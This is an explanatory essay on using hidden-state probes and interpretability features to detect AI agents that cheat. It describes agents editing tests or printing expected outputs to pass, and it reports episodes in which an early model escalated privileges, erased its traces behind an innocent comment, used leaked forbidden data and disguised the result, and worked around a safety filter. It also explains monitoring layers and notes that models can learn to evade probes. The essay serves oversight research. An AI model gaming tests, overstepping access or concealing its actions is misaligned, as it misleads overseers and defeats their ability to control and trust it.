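Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, labelled each attempt by what the agent did instead of by which model it was. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve a competitive-programming problem, and after each turn it received its code's results on some visible tests. In one version of the task, it could also edit the test file. In the other, it could cheat only in the solution itself, for example by printing the expected outputs.

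Suppose the agent has written the faulty `largest` function, which returns 0 for [−3, −1], and a visible test expects −1. An honest agent would repair the function, but a cheating one could change the test's expected value to 0. The shortcut succeeds if every visible test then passes but the function fails a hidden test. If another visible test still fails, the agent has attempted the shortcut but failed.

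The dataset contains 173,561 attempts at problems, each with separate labels for an attempted shortcut and a successful one. GPT-5.4 labelled 136,900 of the attempts, using the problem, the original and final tests, the final code and the results of running it. The other attempts failed the visible tests without changing them, and a rule labelled these as honest. A human annotator checked 305 examples and agreed with the labels on 97% of them.

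How well the probes detected attempted shortcuts depended heavily on whether they were trained on labels for attempts or for successes. When the agent could edit the tests, the test set had 2,478 attempted shortcuts but only 333 successful ones. Probes trained on the success label learned to treat most attempts as honest, and their AUROC for detecting attempts was between 0.13 and 0.65, compared with 0.96 to nearly 1 for probes trained on the attempt label. Training a probe to detect sabotage would involve the same choice, because an agent that tries to plant an overflow but gets the arithmetic wrong produces safe code despite its intent.

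### What the files already show

The next table covers detectors trained on the attempt label. The AUROCs compare only attempts at the same problem, so a detector cannot score well by recognizing problems where cheating is more likely. The last column gives the share of shortcuts a detector catches at a single threshold, chosen to flag about 1% of honest attempts across all problems.

| Evidence | AUROC, all | AUROC, editable tests | AUROC, read-only tests | Caught |
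|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the files | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 83% |
| Static features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 75% |
| Hidden states while writing | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 92% |
| Hidden states and static features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 99% |
| Hidden states while rereading the files | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 98% |

The third row shows the best of several ways to use the hidden states. This method scores each token and averages the eight highest scores, so a few suspicious tokens can determine the classification. Other ways of combining the tokens scored as low as 0.971. All of these methods did far better than the probes for correctness, which separated right from wrong solutions to the same problem poorly.

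The hidden states and the static features tied on AUROC across all problems, with a difference of 0.002 that is well within the margin of error. The static features did better when the agent could edit the tests, and the hidden states did better when it could not. With one threshold for every problem, the hidden states had a clearer lead, and combining them with the static features raised the share of shortcuts caught from 75% to 99%. So the hidden states flagged cheating that this analyzer missed, but the analyzer was simple. It used 22 measurements, such as how many test cases the agent had removed and how many expected outputs appeared as constants in the code.

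The bottom row matters more for the question of hidden purpose. Jiang and colleagues gave the same model the problem and the finished files, and trained probes on its hidden states as it read them. These probes did as well as the combined detector, although they used no hidden states from the writing. The advantage over the static features therefore came from using a language model, and it made little difference whether the model was reading or writing.

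The labels made this outcome likely, because the judge based its verdicts on the files and how they ran, without access to the agent's hidden states. If the files determine whether an attempt counts as a shortcut, the argument from conditional mutual information implies that the agent's hidden states can add no further information. The score of 0.997 is strong evidence that a monitor that needs little compute can catch visible cheating, but the experiment did not test whether probes can detect a purpose that the code conceals.

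The same limit applies to a comparison that seems closer to the question, in which Jiang and colleagues compared shortcuts with honest but wrong solutions on problems with read-only tests. The hidden states of the model that wrote the code separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993, but word frequencies reached 0.981. A program that prints stored answers looks quite different from a failed attempt at an algorithm, whereas a planted overflow looks just like an accidental one.

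A harder test would compare identical files. Researchers could train a model to plant the `>` in response to a trigger, then pair each version of `save_name` it writes that way with an identical file in which the same model made the mistake without the trigger. No analyzer or model that only reads the files could tell the two apart better than chance, so a probe on the writing model could succeed only by using information from outside the file. The probe should not have seen the trigger in training, since it might otherwise just detect the trigger.

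### Cheating with and without permission

The agent in these experiments had instructions to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version explicitly allowed it to recognize the test inputs and print the answers. It was therefore not deceiving anyone in the usual sense. A probe trained on such data could be detecting the use of a permitted shortcut, which may differ internally from breaking a rule.

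Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with more neutral instructions. With read-only tests, the share of attempts that took a shortcut dropped from 22% to 0.9% (37 of 4,000). The existing detector, with its threshold unchanged, caught 27 of the 37 and flagged about four of the 3,963 honest attempts. This result is encouraging, but the 37 shortcuts came from only ten problems.

When the agent could edit the tests, removing the phrase "by any means necessary" made no such difference. The agent took shortcuts in 19.5% of attempts, compared with 16.3% under the original instructions. The new instructions still allowed it to rewrite the test file, so they were a weak prohibition at best. The detector's AUROC within problems was 0.978, almost the same as before.

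Probes on a writing model can also give a warning before the files are finished. The AUROC was 0.794 a tenth of the way through the agent's last turn and 0.917 halfway through. By then the agent had often written earlier versions, and on average about half of the whole attempt was complete, so these scores do not show that the probe detected a plan before the agent had written any code. Still, a monitor using such a probe could sometimes interrupt an agent before it runs a doctored test.

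Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) also reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. Goodfire sells interpretability tools. The word "know" in the title goes further than the finding, because the signal could just reflect the code that the model is writing.

Jiang and colleagues' probes kept working during a few hundred steps of training a model against them, but other experiments have shown that models can learn to evade monitors of this kind.

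### Episodes of concealment in Claude Mythos Preview

One advantage of real cases is that nobody implanted or permitted the behavior. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview examines two cases in which the model broke a restriction while working as a coding agent inside the company, then hid what it had done. Both involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic has not observed this behavior in the final version.

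In the first case, the model needed to edit files it did not have permission to change. It found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have, and designed the code to remove its own traces afterwards. In a code comment, it gave a harmless reason for the removal, which was to keep later file comparisons tidy. Sparse autoencoder features associated with backdoors and malware were active while the model planned the workaround. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active as it wrote and cleaned up the code.

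This case resembles `save_name` because the cleanup has an innocent explanation that a reviewer might accept. The features point to the other explanation. But the model also called its approach "sneaky" in its written description, so a reviewer with the session log would have had good reason to be suspicious without looking at any hidden states.

In the second case, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active while it wrote the search, which suggests that the error was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and with having privileged information became strongly active. The model submitted the leaked number and widened the margin of error around it to make the result look less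 suspicious. Features for avoiding suspicion were active as it did so.

This contrast between an accident and a cover-up is what an investigator would want from hidden states, but it is a single example. Here too, the cover-up was visible in the written reasoning, which included the statement that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

Anthropic checked its reading of the features with a second tool, the activation verbalizer, which describes a hidden state in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains such tools. One copy of the model turns a hidden state into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the hidden state from the text alone. Both improve together because a more informative text allows a better reconstruction. The training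 does not directly reward the text for being true, and Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details. The company treats a concept as well supported only if it appears repeatedly, especially at different tokens.

In both episodes, the verbalizer's descriptions agreed with the features. For example, it described the first model's cleanup as a way to avoid detection. This agreement makes it less likely that researchers had misnamed a feature. But both tools read the same model's hidden states, which also reflect the words the model had just written, so their agreement cannot show that the signal would remain if the model had kept its reasons out of the text. A related tool, the activation oracle tested on C and C++ functions, could not tell repaired code from flawed code. Such descriptions may capture broad themes such as secrecy better than details such as a bounds check.

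In another episode, the features and the verbalizer disagreed. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous permission setting into a script. The model then planned to leave the setting out and add a comment telling the user to supply it. Features for secrecy and policy violations were active while it wrote the comment, although the text mentioned neither. But the verbalizer described the workaround as a legitimate way to do the job. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of getting round a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A feature with an incriminating name is therefore poor evidence of intent on its own.

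A feature for unsafe and risky code can affect a model's behavior, but a high reading can come just before a refusal as well as just before a violation. Anthropic strengthened and weakened such a feature in a session where the model hunted for login credentials. Strengthening it made the model more likely to recognize the task as unsafe and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the credential hunting, because the model then worked by ordinary means and never considered the risky route.

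Anthropic also used such features to search records of the model's training. It flagged a record if one of the chosen features was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model then sorted the flagged records and removed those in which the model had only, for example, read about deception or written a story about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups. The sorting was needed because a feature often responds to a topic rather than to the model's own conduct. The same problem would arise with a programmer's honest work on malware detection.

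### Who can use the signal

Anthropic and OpenAI now use these methods on their own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that tools for translating hidden states into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent and, eventually, human responders. The first layer is a sensible place for a detector that takes little compute but makes mistakes, provided that the later layers also check some of what it does not flag.

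Lindsey gives a reason to expect hidden states to become more important. Recent models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. In Anthropic's two concealment episodes, the written reasoning contained the main clues. If future models leave out such clues, hidden states may be the only record of why a model wrote what it did.

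Most people who review code have no access to that record, whether they use a closed coding agent or maintain an open-source library and get patches from strangers. Probing an open model as it reads the code would probably work for the visible shortcuts in Jiang and colleagues' data, but not for a hidden purpose. For that, the agent's developer would have to run the probe and share the result, and the reviewer would have to trust it.

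Real cases are also too few to measure how well probes detect deliberate flaws. The documented cases mostly involve agents that cheat on a task or get around a restriction, rather than plant vulnerabilities in the code they deliver. Researchers also chose these cases because the behavior was already apparent, which makes a detection rate even harder to estimate.

Even a perfect probe for intent would miss every honest mistake, because the model did not intend the error. It would also miss a flaw that an attacker planted in documentation and an agent copied in good faith, because only the attacker had malicious intent.
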